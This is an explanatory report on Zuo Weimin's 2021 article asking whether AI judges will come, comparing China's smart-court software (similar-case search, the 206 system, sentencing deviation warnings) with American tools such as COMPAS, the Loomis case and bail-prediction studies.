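# Zuo Weimin's "Will the Era of AI Judges Come?"

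## The article, its author and the question it asks

"Will the Era of AI Judges Come?" is an article by Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University, published in Chinese in the fifth issue of *Tribune of Political Science and Law* (政法论坛) for 2021. Its full title is "AI法官的时代会到来吗——基于中外司法人工智能的对比与展望", and the subtitle means "A comparison of Chinese and foreign judicial AI, and an outlook". Judicial AI here means software that performs or supports part of a court's work, from transcribing a hearing to suggesting a sentence. Zuo compared the judicial AI in Chinese courts with the tools used abroad and judged the Chinese kind to be at a "weak form" stage, because it had no part in the key steps of deciding a case and, in particular, no real influence on sentencing. Zuo also criticized developers for modelling what should happen under legal rules, with little statistical study of what judges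 actually do, and thought this would produce only a "trained" AI judge without practical reason.

That summary follows Li Ting's *人工智能时代的司法公正* ("Judicial fairness in the age of artificial intelligence", 2023). This account of the 2021 article is based on scholars who cite it, especially Li Ting, and on Zuo's other work.

According to Li Ting, hardly any Chinese scholars dispute that AI can help courts get through cases faster, but they disagree about whether it can make courts fairer. Optimists expect better hardware and algorithms to produce rulings free of prejudice and emotion. Li Ting places Zuo in the larger, more cautious camp with the legal theorist Lei Lei, who argued in 2022 that AI has insurmountable defects in delivering substantive justice because it is closed, passive and neutral about values. Zuo's objection, at least as Li Ting reports it, is instead to how Chinese developers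 built their systems, which they could in principle build differently.

### Zuo's earlier work on legal AI

Zuo, a scholar of criminal procedure who uses empirical methods, had published at least three articles on legal AI before 2021. Two date from 2018. One, in *Tsinghua Law Journal*, considered the prospects for legal AI in China. The other, in *China Law Review*, examined the similar-case system, software that finds earlier judgments resembling the current case so that judges decide similar cases the same way. The third, *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"; Zuo 2019), appeared in *Global Law Review* and already contrasts China with other countries.

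Zuo had some first-hand knowledge of the subject. In the 2019 article, Zuo mentions interviewing judges in an unnamed city ("city C" in "province S") and reviewing court-technology projects for the Ministry of Science and Technology, where the size of the grants astonished Zuo. Zuo also describes a European conference on empirical legal research where professors of all ages took a full day of statistics training before the proceedings began. The experience convinced Zuo that Chinese law faculties needed the same training.

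### Smart courts, and why China wanted them

The Chinese software in Zuo's comparison belongs to a programme called the smart court (智慧法院). Zhou Qiang introduced the term in January 2016 as president of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, which also sets policy for lower courts. In April 2017 the Supreme People's Court defined a smart court as one that handles all its services online, discloses the legal process as the law requires, and offers "comprehensive all-around intelligent services" (translated in Chen and Li, 2020, *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*). AI is only one part of the programme. Much of the rest is ordinary digitisation, such as electronic filing. The Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2021, which Li Ting quotes, gives totals of 120 million judgments published online and 11.59 million hearings streamed.

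The most familiar reason for the programme is workload. Benjamin Chen, who co-wrote the 2020 study, explained the causes in Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*. The state had steered disputes away from "letters and visits", the practice of petitioning officials, and towards the courts, so lawsuits multiplied. A reform of the judiciary also set a quota on judges and sharply cut the number of court officials who could decide cases. In 2018 local courts concluded about 25.2 million cases, 10.6% more than the year before. They had a little over 120,000 judges, so each judge averaged more than 200 cases that year, or about four a week.

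Hiring more judges would not fix this quickly. Zhuhao Wang, a specialist in evidence law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told an interviewer for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that few trained lawyers want the job. Pay is low, and the hours are so long that news reports of judges dying from overwork are easy to find. Chinese judges also have to investigate the facts themselves, so each case is more work for them than for an American judge.

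Chen and Li add motives that have less to do with speed. Chinese judges had been under such pressure to settle cases by mediation that they sometimes forced agreements on the parties. A machine in the court lobby that estimates a plaintiff's chances could encourage people to settle without pressure from a judge. National ambition was another motive. Applicants in China filed more than half of the 933 legal-technology patents registered worldwide in 2018.

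The idea of computerised courts is much older than the programme. Li Ting traces it in China to a 1983 article by Gong Xiangrui and Li Keqiang on computerising legal work. But the political push dates from 2016, when Zhou told the World Internet Conference that the court would actively promote AI in the justice system. In March 2017 Li Keqiang, by then premier, mentioned AI in the government's annual work report, and in July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI development. That same month President Xi Jinping called for combining judicial reform with modern technology.

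Local courts took up the theme enthusiastically. For example, Cui Yadong, then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, described Shanghai's courts as leaping from big data and "Internet+" to "AI+" in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (2017). Shanghai's showpiece was the 206 system, an AI assistant for criminal cases that mainly checks evidence against set standards. The high courts of Shanghai and three neighbouring provinces also signed a cooperation agreement with iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition.

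The central government did not design most of this software. Chen and Li write that it mostly encourages and facilitates the work, and leaves the methods to local authorities and private companies. Wang adds that provincial courts compete with one another and that the Supreme People's Court rewards successful projects. This arrangement encourages pilots, but it also gives each court a reason to describe its own pilot generously, so official accounts from these years may be too favorable.

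How far the leadership meant to go was less clear. In 2020 Zhou stressed in public that AI could assist judges but not replace them. Yet the court's smart-court plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted 50 projects, and Wang, who had read the plan, said several of them concerned AI judging. Wang thought the policy line was cautious but the research was very aggressive. Zuo's article appeared in the first year of that plan, so the question in its title was still open for the people running the courts.

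### Three things "AI judge" can mean

The phrase "AI judge" causes confusion because people use it for quite different machines. A similar term, "robot judge", has appeared in Chinese legal writing since at least 2000. Yang Yanchao, in *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析* ("A jurisprudential analysis of the use of AI in adjudication"), credits it to Zhang Baosheng's book of that year on legal reasoning, which sorted legal expert systems by whether they served lawyers, judges or the public. Another book, published a year later, described a future "robot judge" that would take part in trials as the human judge's assistant, so from early on the term could mean a helper as well as a replacement.

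Li Zheng's *人工智能与事实认定* ("Artificial intelligence and fact-finding") offers a finer scale, with four levels of AI involvement in the courts. At the shallowest level, software takes over repetitive work such as looking up statutes and recording hearings. At the second, it helps to gather evidence and draft judgments. At the third, it analyses large numbers of past judgments and gives the judge a prediction to consult. At the deepest, it takes a direct part in the decision, for example by scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend or by calculating a reasonable sentence.

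To answer Zuo's question, we only need to distinguish clerical help, advice on the decision, and the decision itself. Clerical help covers Li Zheng's first two levels. Chinese courts had adopted it widely by 2021, when, according to Wang, more than 2,000 of them had automatic speech recognition. Speech recognition saves clerks a lot of work and does not affect who wins.

Systems that advise judges are harder to classify. Li Zheng puts risk scores at the deepest level because sentencing is part of judging, and cites the *Loomis* case, in which a Wisconsin court accepted a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, as one input to a sentence. But a human judge still passed that sentence, so this report treats COMPAS as an adviser and reserves "AI judge" in the strict sense for a system that would itself decide cases. The worry is that advice can in effect become the decision if judges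 stop questioning it. When the interviewer asked whether sentencing recommendations might slowly make judges unaccustomed to judging for themselves, Wang agreed there was cause for concern.

The title of Zuo's 2021 article refers to AI deciding cases, but his "weak form" conclusion is mostly about AI advising judges. He found that Chinese software had barely begun to influence the steps where a judge exercises judgment, let alone take them over. China is far ahead in judicial AI if transcription counts, but has much less of it if the term covers only tools that affect the outcome.

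### "Hot" talk and "cold" courtrooms

The 2021 comparison builds on the thesis of Zuo's 2019 article that, in China, policy and scholarship on legal AI were "hot" while its use in courtrooms was "cold". In the United States, government support was far weaker, but local use was more substantial.

Zuo used publication counts to show the growth in scholarly interest. A search of CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, for "law" together with "artificial intelligence" found at most 10 to 15 items a year before 2016, and fewer than ten in many years. The count was 62 in 2016 and 288 in 2017. A keyword count is a crude measure and a poor guide to the papers' quality. Zuo was critical of the papers he read. Many dealt with whether an AI could be a legal person, or how the law should treat an AI that sat on a company board, and one author had proposed a scale of punishments for robots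 that ran from deleting data to permanent destruction. Very few dealt with how the technology worked or what a court might do with it.

Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of the anti-intellectual turn in AI law research"), also saw explosive growth from 2017 in writing on AI in criminal law, Liu's own field, and suspected that the State Council's plan had contributed to it. Liu complained that authors were inflating an academic bubble by attaching "AI" to any legal topic and inventing false problems.

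Zuo's evidence for the cold is thinner, though it points the same way. Judges in city C complained that their similar-case system did not find closely matching cases, and some judges in Jiangsu province said they did not use their province's much-publicised system at all. These remarks come from only a few courts and are not backed by usage figures. Chen's comments in the Judicature International interview a few years later support them. He said judges' feedback on such tools had generally not been very positive, and called the success of AI in Chinese courts "a little overblown".

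The foreign successes in Zuo's 2019 article include risk scores that courts in some US states were using for bail and parole. They also include academic models that re-analysed old bail decisions, and a contest in which software reviewed contracts faster than lawyers did, though courts were using neither the models nor the contract software. Zuo openly counted research towards the foreign total but assessed the Chinese systems by whether judges used them, which biases the comparison against China.

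Zuo attributed the difference in discussion to public and government attitudes. People in the West had grown up with *The Terminator* and with warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and a strong culture of individual rights made their governments wary of letting anyone exploit personal data. In China, most people saw AI as a useful tool, and the state saw it as a way to overtake richer countries.

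Zuo gave more technical reasons for the difference in practice. Western researchers had worked on law and AI for decades, whereas Chinese officials and scholars had mostly discovered the subject after the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. The best Chinese engineers went to internet companies or finance. Law professors rarely knew statistics, and the leading journals were reluctant to publish quantitative work. Developers mostly applied general-purpose AI to law with little adaptation.

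Zuo thought China had an advantage only in data. Its courts publish judgments in a single national database, the largest of its kind in the world, while European courts generally keep theirs offline and most American felony cases end in plea bargains that leave little reasoning to study. But he warned against relying too heavily on the database. Some kinds of case are largely missing from it, including many official-corruption cases and suits against the government. Published judgments also omit much of how the judges reached their decisions, since deliberations and internal reports stay in the court's files.

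Money, training and better records could reduce most of these obstacles, and Zuo was hopeful about that. He suggested in the 2019 article that, with enough accurate data, legal AI might one day outdo human judges in some areas. Ji Weidong argued in *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, published in English in early 2021, that technology had already altered the trial process deeply and extensively, and he urged caution for that reason. Zuo's 2021 article starts from nearly the opposite observation, that the software had so far changed very little about how Chinese judges decide cases.

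## What AI did in Chinese courts, and why Zuo found it weak

Around 2020, three kinds of software came closest to doing the judge's work in Chinese courts. One searched for similar cases, one checked evidence, and one suggested sentences and warned judges when their sentences were unusual. Shuai Yinan, then a doctoral student in Shanghai, described these tools in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* ("The practical possibilities and necessary limits of AI-assisted adjudication", 2020), relying largely on what courts and officials had published. Zuo's 2019 article reports what some judges thought of them.

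### Similar-case search

A similar-case system starts from documents in the case file, such as the decision approving an arrest or the record of a search. A neural network, a model that learns patterns from data, picks out the offender, the act and its target in these documents. It is trained on old cases in which those elements are labelled. The system then searches its database for judgments with matching elements and shows them to the judge, along with the relevant statutes and the Supreme People's Court's interpretations of them.

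This is more than a keyword search, but the results depend on how accurate the labels are. Shuai gives the example of robbery inside a home. One defendant breaks in to rob the occupants, while another breaks in to steal and turns violent on the spot. Software has trouble telling the two apart in a long judgment, so it gives both the same label, and the judge receives cases that may have little in common beyond an article of the criminal code.

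Shuai also gives a more worrying example. Before the Supreme People's Court gave clear guidance, courts disagreed about whether taking virtual property, such as items in an online game, was theft or the separate crime of illegally obtaining computer data. The software searched under whichever charge the prosecutor had chosen, so a judge deciding between the two saw only cases under that charge.

The judges Zuo interviewed in city C had simpler complaints. The official tool's matches were imprecise, and its cases came from only a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong. The cases also clustered in certain years and were missing from others. Many judges ended up connecting to the outside internet to use a commercial search service, so they evidently wanted such a tool but found the official one inadequate.

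More data would fix the gaps in provinces and years. It would not by itself fix the labels.

### The 206 system

The 206 system takes its name from 6 February 2017, when visiting Party leaders assigned the Shanghai High People's Court to build it. The software reads scanned files from the police, prosecutors and courts, and extracts the key facts from each piece of evidence. It compares these facts with a list of what the law requires for that offence at that stage of the case, from the opening of the investigation to the trial. It also looks for gaps and contradictions between pieces of evidence. It then gives the official handling the file a set of warnings.

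People wrote the lists, and by October 2017, according to Cui, the project had completed them for seven offences, with 1,039 standards in total. The system later covered 71 offences. By mid-2017, its database held 16 million judgments and nearly 950,000 legal provisions.

Cui also gives figures for the trial run, which began in May 2017 at 25 police stations, prosecutors' offices and courts. By the end of October the system had taken in 65 cases containing 20,192 pieces of evidence and had found 48 flaws, or about one for every 420 pieces. These figures are little help in judging how well the system worked, because they don't show how many flaws it missed, how many of its warnings were wrong, or whether a careful clerk would have caught the same 48.

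In January 2019 a Shanghai court used the system during a trial for the first time, in a robbery and murder case. It transcribed the hearing, found documents in the file and showed them on a screen when a lawyer or judge mentioned them. This was useful, but closer to a clerk's work than a judge's.

Zuo's main criticism of the 206 system comes from another scholar, Liu Pinxin, who wrote in 2017 that it mostly checked whether evidence was legally in order and still faced "some obstacles" in reviewing its substance. Confirming that a confession is signed and dated is much easier for software than judging whether it is true. Li Zheng explains that part of the difficulty is that software must first turn evidence into data, and then relies mainly on probabilities rather than causes. A judge needs to think about causes when deciding whether a suspect's story is coherent.

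The shared lists also carry a risk. Liu Zifan, then a master's student, pointed out in *司法人工智能* ("Judicial AI", 2022) that the police, the prosecutors and the courts all use the 206 system, although under Chinese law they are supposed to check one another. If the software passes a file at the police station, it will probably pass the same file again at the prosecutor's office. Cui sees the shared standards as a strength because they push the police to collect evidence properly from the start. Both could be right, since a common list should catch a missing signature early, but if the list leaves something out, all three institutions may miss it. Liu Zifan gives no actual case of this. He suggests letting defence lawyers use the system too.

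### Sentencing suggestions and deviation warnings

The 206 system also had a model that suggested sentences to judges. To build it, the developers extracted the criminal act, the defendant's state of mind, and conduct before and after the crime from 300,000 theft cases across the country. They then added general circumstances that usually affect a sentence. Shuai takes this description from a book by Cui, whose court built the system.

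Deviation warnings apply after the judge has reached a decision. The software compares the decision with judgments in similar cases from the same court and the courts above it. If the decision differs markedly from 85% of them, the software alerts the judge. If the judge keeps the sentence, the system automatically sends it to the head of the division for discussion.

These warnings are the best evidence against the view that Chinese judicial AI was weak. Shuai reports that some systems blocked a case from moving to the next step if the deviation was too large, while others sent it to the court's senior judges for discussion. This gave judges a reason to change the sentence to avoid the trouble. Shuai thought the software could then end up determining decisions rather than assisting with them. Even inaccurate software could have this effect, because the pressure comes from the court's management.

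It is unclear how often this happened, because Shuai gives no figures for warnings or changed sentences, and Zuo's judges in city C were talking about a search tool they were free to ignore. Zuo's claim that AI had no real influence on sentencing may well have been true of most courts in 2021, but it is harder to accept for courts where the warnings had this kind of force.

Shuai proposed separating two kinds of rule. Software could freeze a case that had passed a fixed deadline, as a system Shuai saw in Heilongjiang province did. Where the law leaves a decision to the judge, the software should only advise, and judges should not be penalized for disagreeing with it. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reported a similar official position. In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, said that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can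 bear judicial responsibility. But a judge who bears that responsibility may also feel safer giving a sentence that the software will not flag.

### Rules turned into a graph

In 2021, Zuo complained that developers modelled legal rules instead of what judges do. According to Li Ting's summary, they did this with knowledge graphs. Zuo called the resulting models normative, in contrast to empirical models, which estimate a result from past cases.

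A knowledge graph is a network of legal concepts, facts and rules joined by labelled links. To build one for theft from the top down, legal experts first list the concepts that matter, such as the value of the goods, a prior record, a confession and voluntary surrender. They then draw the links, for example from "voluntary surrender" to "lighter sentence". Engineers teach the software which phrases in a case file match each concept. When a new file arrives, the software marks the concepts it finds and follows the links to a result.

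In the 2019 article, Zuo wrote that Chinese developers generally built their graphs this way, by hand. He saw no real progress on the bottom-up alternative, in which software finds the concepts and links in a large number of documents.

A lawyer can inspect every link in a handmade graph, but the graph contains only what its makers thought of, and the software can use only the concepts it recognises in the file. For example, according to Shuai, software easily recognises the standard phrase for turning oneself in. But if the file records that the suspect's parents went with him to the police station, or that he ran there after his sister scolded him, the software may miss the surrender. The defendant could then lose a sentence reduction that the law allows.

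Zuo called the likely product a "trained" AI judge. The word is confusing because engineers use it for any model that learns from data, including the empirical kind that Zuo preferred. Zuo seems to mean something closer to "drilled", a system that repeats the rules its makers gave it. Zuo thought such a system would lack practical reason, the philosophers' term for working out what to do in a particular situation, including one that the rules don't cover.

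Shuai discusses an example from Wuxi, though not in connection with Zuo. A couple had died and left frozen embryos, and no rule covered who should have them. The appeal court based its decision on ethics, the grief of the couple's parents, who had lost their only children, and the special interests at stake. It gave both sets of parents the right to look after the embryos and decide what happened to them. A graph of existing rules could not have led to that result.

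Other Chinese scholars draw similar distinctions. Yu Chengfeng, in *法律人工智能新范式* ("A new paradigm for legal AI", 2024), contrasts rule-based with data-based models of legal reasoning and traces them to two old schools of AI research, one based on symbols and the other on neural networks. Ma Changshan, in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The reshaping effect of judicial AI and its limits", 2020), argues that turning rules into code can help courts treat people consistently but can hardly deliver just results in difficult cases.

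### An invented example

Suppose a defendant has stolen a phone. All the numbers here are invented. The rules set a baseline of 12 months, add 20% for a prior record and take off 10% for confessing. This defendant has a record and has confessed. The two adjustments add up to plus 10%, so a normative model gives 12 × 1.10 = 13.2 months. (Even this requires a choice. Applying the adjustments one after the other gives 12 × 1.20 × 0.90 = 12.96 months, so the rules have to say which method to use.)

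An empirical model starts from past judgments. A researcher collects several thousand phone thefts and runs a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor goes with a longer or shorter sentence. Suppose the result is:

months = 11 + 2.5 (if prior record) − 1.5 (if confessed) − 2 (if the defendant supports a young child)

The invented rules do not mention children, but the judges were apparently more lenient towards parents. If our defendant has a young child, the estimate is 11 + 2.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 10 months, or 3.2 months less than the rules give.

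The figure of 13.2 follows from the rules, and the judge can check each step. But the judge can't learn from it whether other judges follow those rules, or whether 20% is a fair increase for a prior record. The figure of 10 is the average that similar defendants received. That average may not be lawful or fair, and it doesn't prove that the child was the reason. Defendants with children may have done better because they more often had a good lawyer.

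The factors in Shanghai's theft model look like those in the rules, but the developers apparently used the 300,000 cases to work out how much each should count, which is an empirical method. If Cui's description is accurate, Zuo's diagnosis was too broad to describe all Chinese systems, though it fits the handmade evidence lists and graphs better. The Shanghai example does not refute the claim that AI had little influence on sentences, because an empirical model can still have little effect.

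### What the court data leaves out

An empirical model needs good records of what judges did and why. Chinese courts were adding to the national database, which Zuo counted as China's one advantage, and scanning decades of paper files. At a review meeting for government research grants, Zuo heard one team say it could raise the accuracy of text recognition on these scans to over 80%. That would be impressive for old paper, but at close to 80% accuracy, many dates and prison terms would be wrong.

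Zuo thought that court records in Europe and the United States were worse than China's. Some European judgments were not online, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, made it harder to put them there. Plea bargains limited the American records, and the felony cases that do reach trial mostly go to a jury, which gives no reasons for its verdict. Many states also keep incomplete trial records, and Zuo believed this was why American researchers who predict rulings had concentrated on the Supreme Court.

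But the size of the Chinese database does not make up for the missing corruption cases and suits against the government. It covers drunk driving well, so a model of drunk-driving sentences might be reasonable. A model of how courts treat officials, however, would rest on an unrepresentative sample.

Zuo also warned that published judgments omit the deliberations kept in the court's files and may hide political and social considerations. Li Ting similarly says that when several legal grounds compete, judges weigh morality, policy and social effects without spelling out each one.

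In the phone theft example, the regression could include the young child as a factor only because the judges mentioned it in their judgments. If they had been lenient to parents without writing it down, the model would have lacked that factor, and the shorter sentences would have looked like random variation or the effect of something else parents had in common, such as confessing more often. So Zuo's preferred method depends on the information he said was missing from the Chinese records.

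### Would an empirical model judge better?

Even with complete records, a model that learns from past judges also learns their mistakes. Li Ting cites the American legal scholar Sandra Mayson's phrase "bias in, bias out". If courts have punished migrants more harshly than locals for the same theft, an accurate empirical model will recommend harsher sentences for migrants. Ji Weidong warns in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argumentation in the age of AI") that software that makes judgments more consistent can also encourage discrimination.

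Old judgments can also mislead because Chinese courts follow judicial policy as well as statutes, and policy changes. Shuai notes that similar cases from different years or regions may have ended differently because policy differed, so developers need to find those cases and remove or mark them. A regression that pools ten years of judgments without this step will average several policies, and the result may match none of them.

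Deviation warnings could make this worse. If judges change their sentences to avoid an alert, the changed sentences enter the database, and the next version of the model learns from them. The judgments would become more alike each year, and the model would seem more accurate, even if the original average was wrong.

An empirical model would not supply practical reason either. In the frozen embryo case, it would have helped no more than a knowledge graph, because there was no body of earlier cases to learn from. Zuo was right that Chinese developers needed to study what judges do, but a system built on that study would still be "trained", this time on judges' habits.

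An empirical model is more useful for examining the courts than for guiding a judge's decisions. In the invented example, the gap between 13.2 and 10 months may mean that the rules are too harsh on parents, or that judges are ignoring rules they ought to follow. Comparing the two models can reveal the gap, but someone still has to decide whether the rules or the judges are right.

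## The foreign tools on the other side of the comparison

COMPAS, the best-known foreign tool in Zuo's 2019 article, is an empirical model, the kind Zuo thought Chinese developers neglected. It estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, whereas the regression in the phone theft example estimated sentences.

### How a risk score works

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe designed it to help prison and probation officials decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. Its information comes from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The questionnaire has 137 items, according to Dominic Theos's *Judicial Systems in the Age of Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, an undergraduate research project on American and Chinese courts.

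The software weights the answers, combines them into a total and compares that total with those of a reference group. Judges see three bars, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes as showing the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Each bar runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counting as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

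Northpointe keeps its weights secret, so here is an invented tool of the same type:

total = 1 × (earlier arrests) + 2 × (failures on probation) + 3 (if unemployed) − 0.2 × (age)

An unemployed man of 25 with four arrests and one failure on probation scores 4 + 2 + 3 − 5 = 4. A man of 45 with the same history scores 0. If 4 is higher than 85% of the reference group's scores, the younger man falls in the ninth decile, and the judge sees a 9. The 9 means that his answers resemble those of a group that reoffends more than most, not that he has a 90% chance of reoffending.

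The results can look odd in individual cases. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age, and has a record of failing supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even with no violent offence on file.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the Loomis case in 2017, calls an assessment like COMPAS "an actuarial measure". That description is more accurate than Theos's, which classes COMPAS as deep learning, the technique behind modern neural networks. American justice agencies were already using actuarial tools to supervise released offenders by 1923.

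A common test of accuracy is how often the tool gives a person who reoffended a higher score than a person who did not. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect tool would achieve 1. Wisconsin's lawyers cited a review of COMPAS studies whose results ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. In California, researchers reported in 2010 that the general score reached 0.70, the conventional standard, but the violence score did not. COMPAS therefore usually did better than chance, but a judge could easily encounter a defendant it had put in the wrong band.

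### The Loomis case

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, saying he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Officials then prepared a background report for the judge and attached his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk measures. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone.

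The prosecutor brought up the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure, because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score assessed him as a member of a group, and the formula used his sex. A forensic psychologist testified for him that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

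In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis. On secrecy, it said he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record that came with the report, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests. On group data, it said a judge who also weighs other factors still gives an individual sentence. It accepted the use of sex as a factor because men reoffend more often than women, and a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both.

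But the court attached conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider them when assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as the score isn't the deciding factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised questions about racial bias, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that it was not developed for sentencing.

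These conditions are hard to apply. For a borderline defendant, deciding that community supervision would be unsafe is nearly the same as deciding on prison. Loomis's judge had mentioned the scores while ruling out probation. The court upheld the sentence because it found that the judge had given them "little or no weight".

Li Zheng reads the ruling as formal recognition that AI may legitimately take part in sentencing, which is too strong given what the court prohibited. Zuo goes further in the 2019 article, calling COMPAS an "intelligent sentencing system" and writing that some American states use such tools to set the length of prison terms. Wisconsin's ruling forbids that use, and Indiana's highest court had set a similar limit in 2010. Practice may have been looser elsewhere. Pennsylvania, for example, had passed a law calling for a risk tool to help determine appropriate sentences.

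Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The Court invited the federal government's views in March 2017, received them in May and refused the petition on 26 June, without giving reasons (*Loomis v. Wisconsin*, 2017). Zuo suggests, as a guess, that the nine justices may not yet have been sure whether AI belonged in the courts or how far its use should go.

The U.S. Department of Justice had given the justices more ordinary reasons to refuse the case. Wisconsin's highest court had approved only a narrow use of the scores, and the judge said he would have passed the same sentence without them, so Loomis would probably gain nothing by winning. The issue was also new enough that only one other state's highest court had considered a similar question, and the department wanted lower courts to work on it first. This is close to Zuo's guess, but nobody outside the Supreme Court knows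 which reasons persuaded it. A refusal to hear a case also isn't a ruling that the lower court was right.

### Secrecy

The Wisconsin court's answer on secrecy covers only part of the problem. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight, and his lawyer couldn't bring in an expert to argue the point. The U.S. Department of Justice accepted that a secret formula could hide a flaw that a defendant could not effectively counter. It thought this did not matter much when the score had so little effect, but might matter if a score fixed a presumptive prison term.

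This kind of tool doesn't need a secret formula. Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had developed risk assessments with public formulas, so defendants there could see which facts counted and by how much. The remaining argument for secrecy is commercial, because Northpointe regards its formula as a trade secret.

### The dispute over racial bias

In May 2016, two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

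Northpointe disputed the analysis, replying mainly that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both descriptions can be true of the same tool, as a small invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |

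In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend (30 of 50 in group A and 12 of 20 in group B), so the tool is fair by Northpointe's standard. It also catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group. But it is very unfair by ProPublica's standard, because it wrongly rates as high risk 40% of the people in group A who do not reoffend (20 of 50), compared with 10% in group B (8 of 80).

Better programming would not remove the conflict. To bring group A's rate of false alarms down to 10%, the tool could wrongly give a high rating to only 5 people in that group. It would then have to miss many more of group A's reoffenders, or a high rating would mean something different in each group. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues published a general proof that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no score can meet all of these standards at once unless it predicts perfectly.

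Someone therefore has to choose which error matters more, and that is a moral and political decision. The figures also depend on how studies measure reoffending. Most count new arrests, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups reflects policing.

The courts in the Loomis case never ruled on any of this. Loomis told the Wisconsin court that possible racial discrimination was not at issue in his appeal. His later petition to the US Supreme Court did mention race, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

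### The bail study

The most impressive foreign result in the 2019 article comes from a project on bail, also led by Kleinberg. By Zuo's account, the team trained a model on more than 150,000 American felony cases and found that it predicted better than judges, especially where judges had misused information that was not in the file. Following the model's advice could cut the jail population by 25% without increasing crime, or cut crime by 20% without increasing the jail population.

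The published paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), gives larger headline figures for New York City: up to 41.9% fewer people in jail, or up to 24.7% less crime. Zuo's figures probably come from the paper's secondary analysis of felony defendants across the country, where the gains were smaller. In the New York analysis, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, because state law required judges to consider only that risk when setting bail.

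All these gains come from simulations on past cases, where researchers can see what released defendants did but not what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose 100 people have identical files. The judge releases 60 and jails the 40 who arrive at the hearing drunk, which the file does not record. Of the 60 released, six commit a crime. A model trained on those 60 estimates a 10% risk and recommends releasing all 100. If the other 40 would have offended at a rate of 40%, releasing them leads to 16 more crimes, and the true risk for the whole group is 22%. Testing the model only on released defendants would not reveal the mistake.

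Kleinberg's team dealt with this by using differences between judges. New York's courts assigned cases more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the model to pick the riskiest of them for jail, until the number jailed matched a stricter judge's. They knew what each of these defendants had done after release, so they could compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's results, and the model did better.

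This works well for deciding whom else to jail. It is less helpful for deciding whether to release people whom even lenient judges jailed, because there is still no record of what those people would have done if released. The study provides strong evidence that judges often misjudge risk. It doesn't show what would happen if judges saw the model's advice, since they might ignore it or follow it only when they already agreed with it.

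Zuo cites another re-analysis of old files, covering 280,000 cases from the New Orleans prosecutor's office between 1988 and 1998. It estimated that a good algorithm could lower the risk of reoffending by 5% to 9%.

### Predicting the Supreme Court

Daniel Katz and two colleagues predicted rulings instead of conduct. Their model covered about 28,000 US Supreme Court decisions and 240,000 votes by individual justices from 1816 to 2015. For each period, it learned only from earlier cases. It correctly predicted 70.2% of the decisions and 71.9% of the votes. Zuo gives the same figures as the published paper, *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017).

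Zuo adds that legal scholars predict 66% of results correctly. No panel of scholars forecast two centuries of cases, so that figure must come from a different and much smaller set, and the gap of about four points means little. Katz and his colleagues used a more useful comparison, a simple rule that always guesses the most common result so far. Over the last hundred years of the data, their model beat this rule by nearly 5%, which is a real improvement but much less striking than 70% sounds. A model can also predict a vote correctly from the justice's past record without being able to give a legal reason for it.

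### American courts in 2025 and 2026

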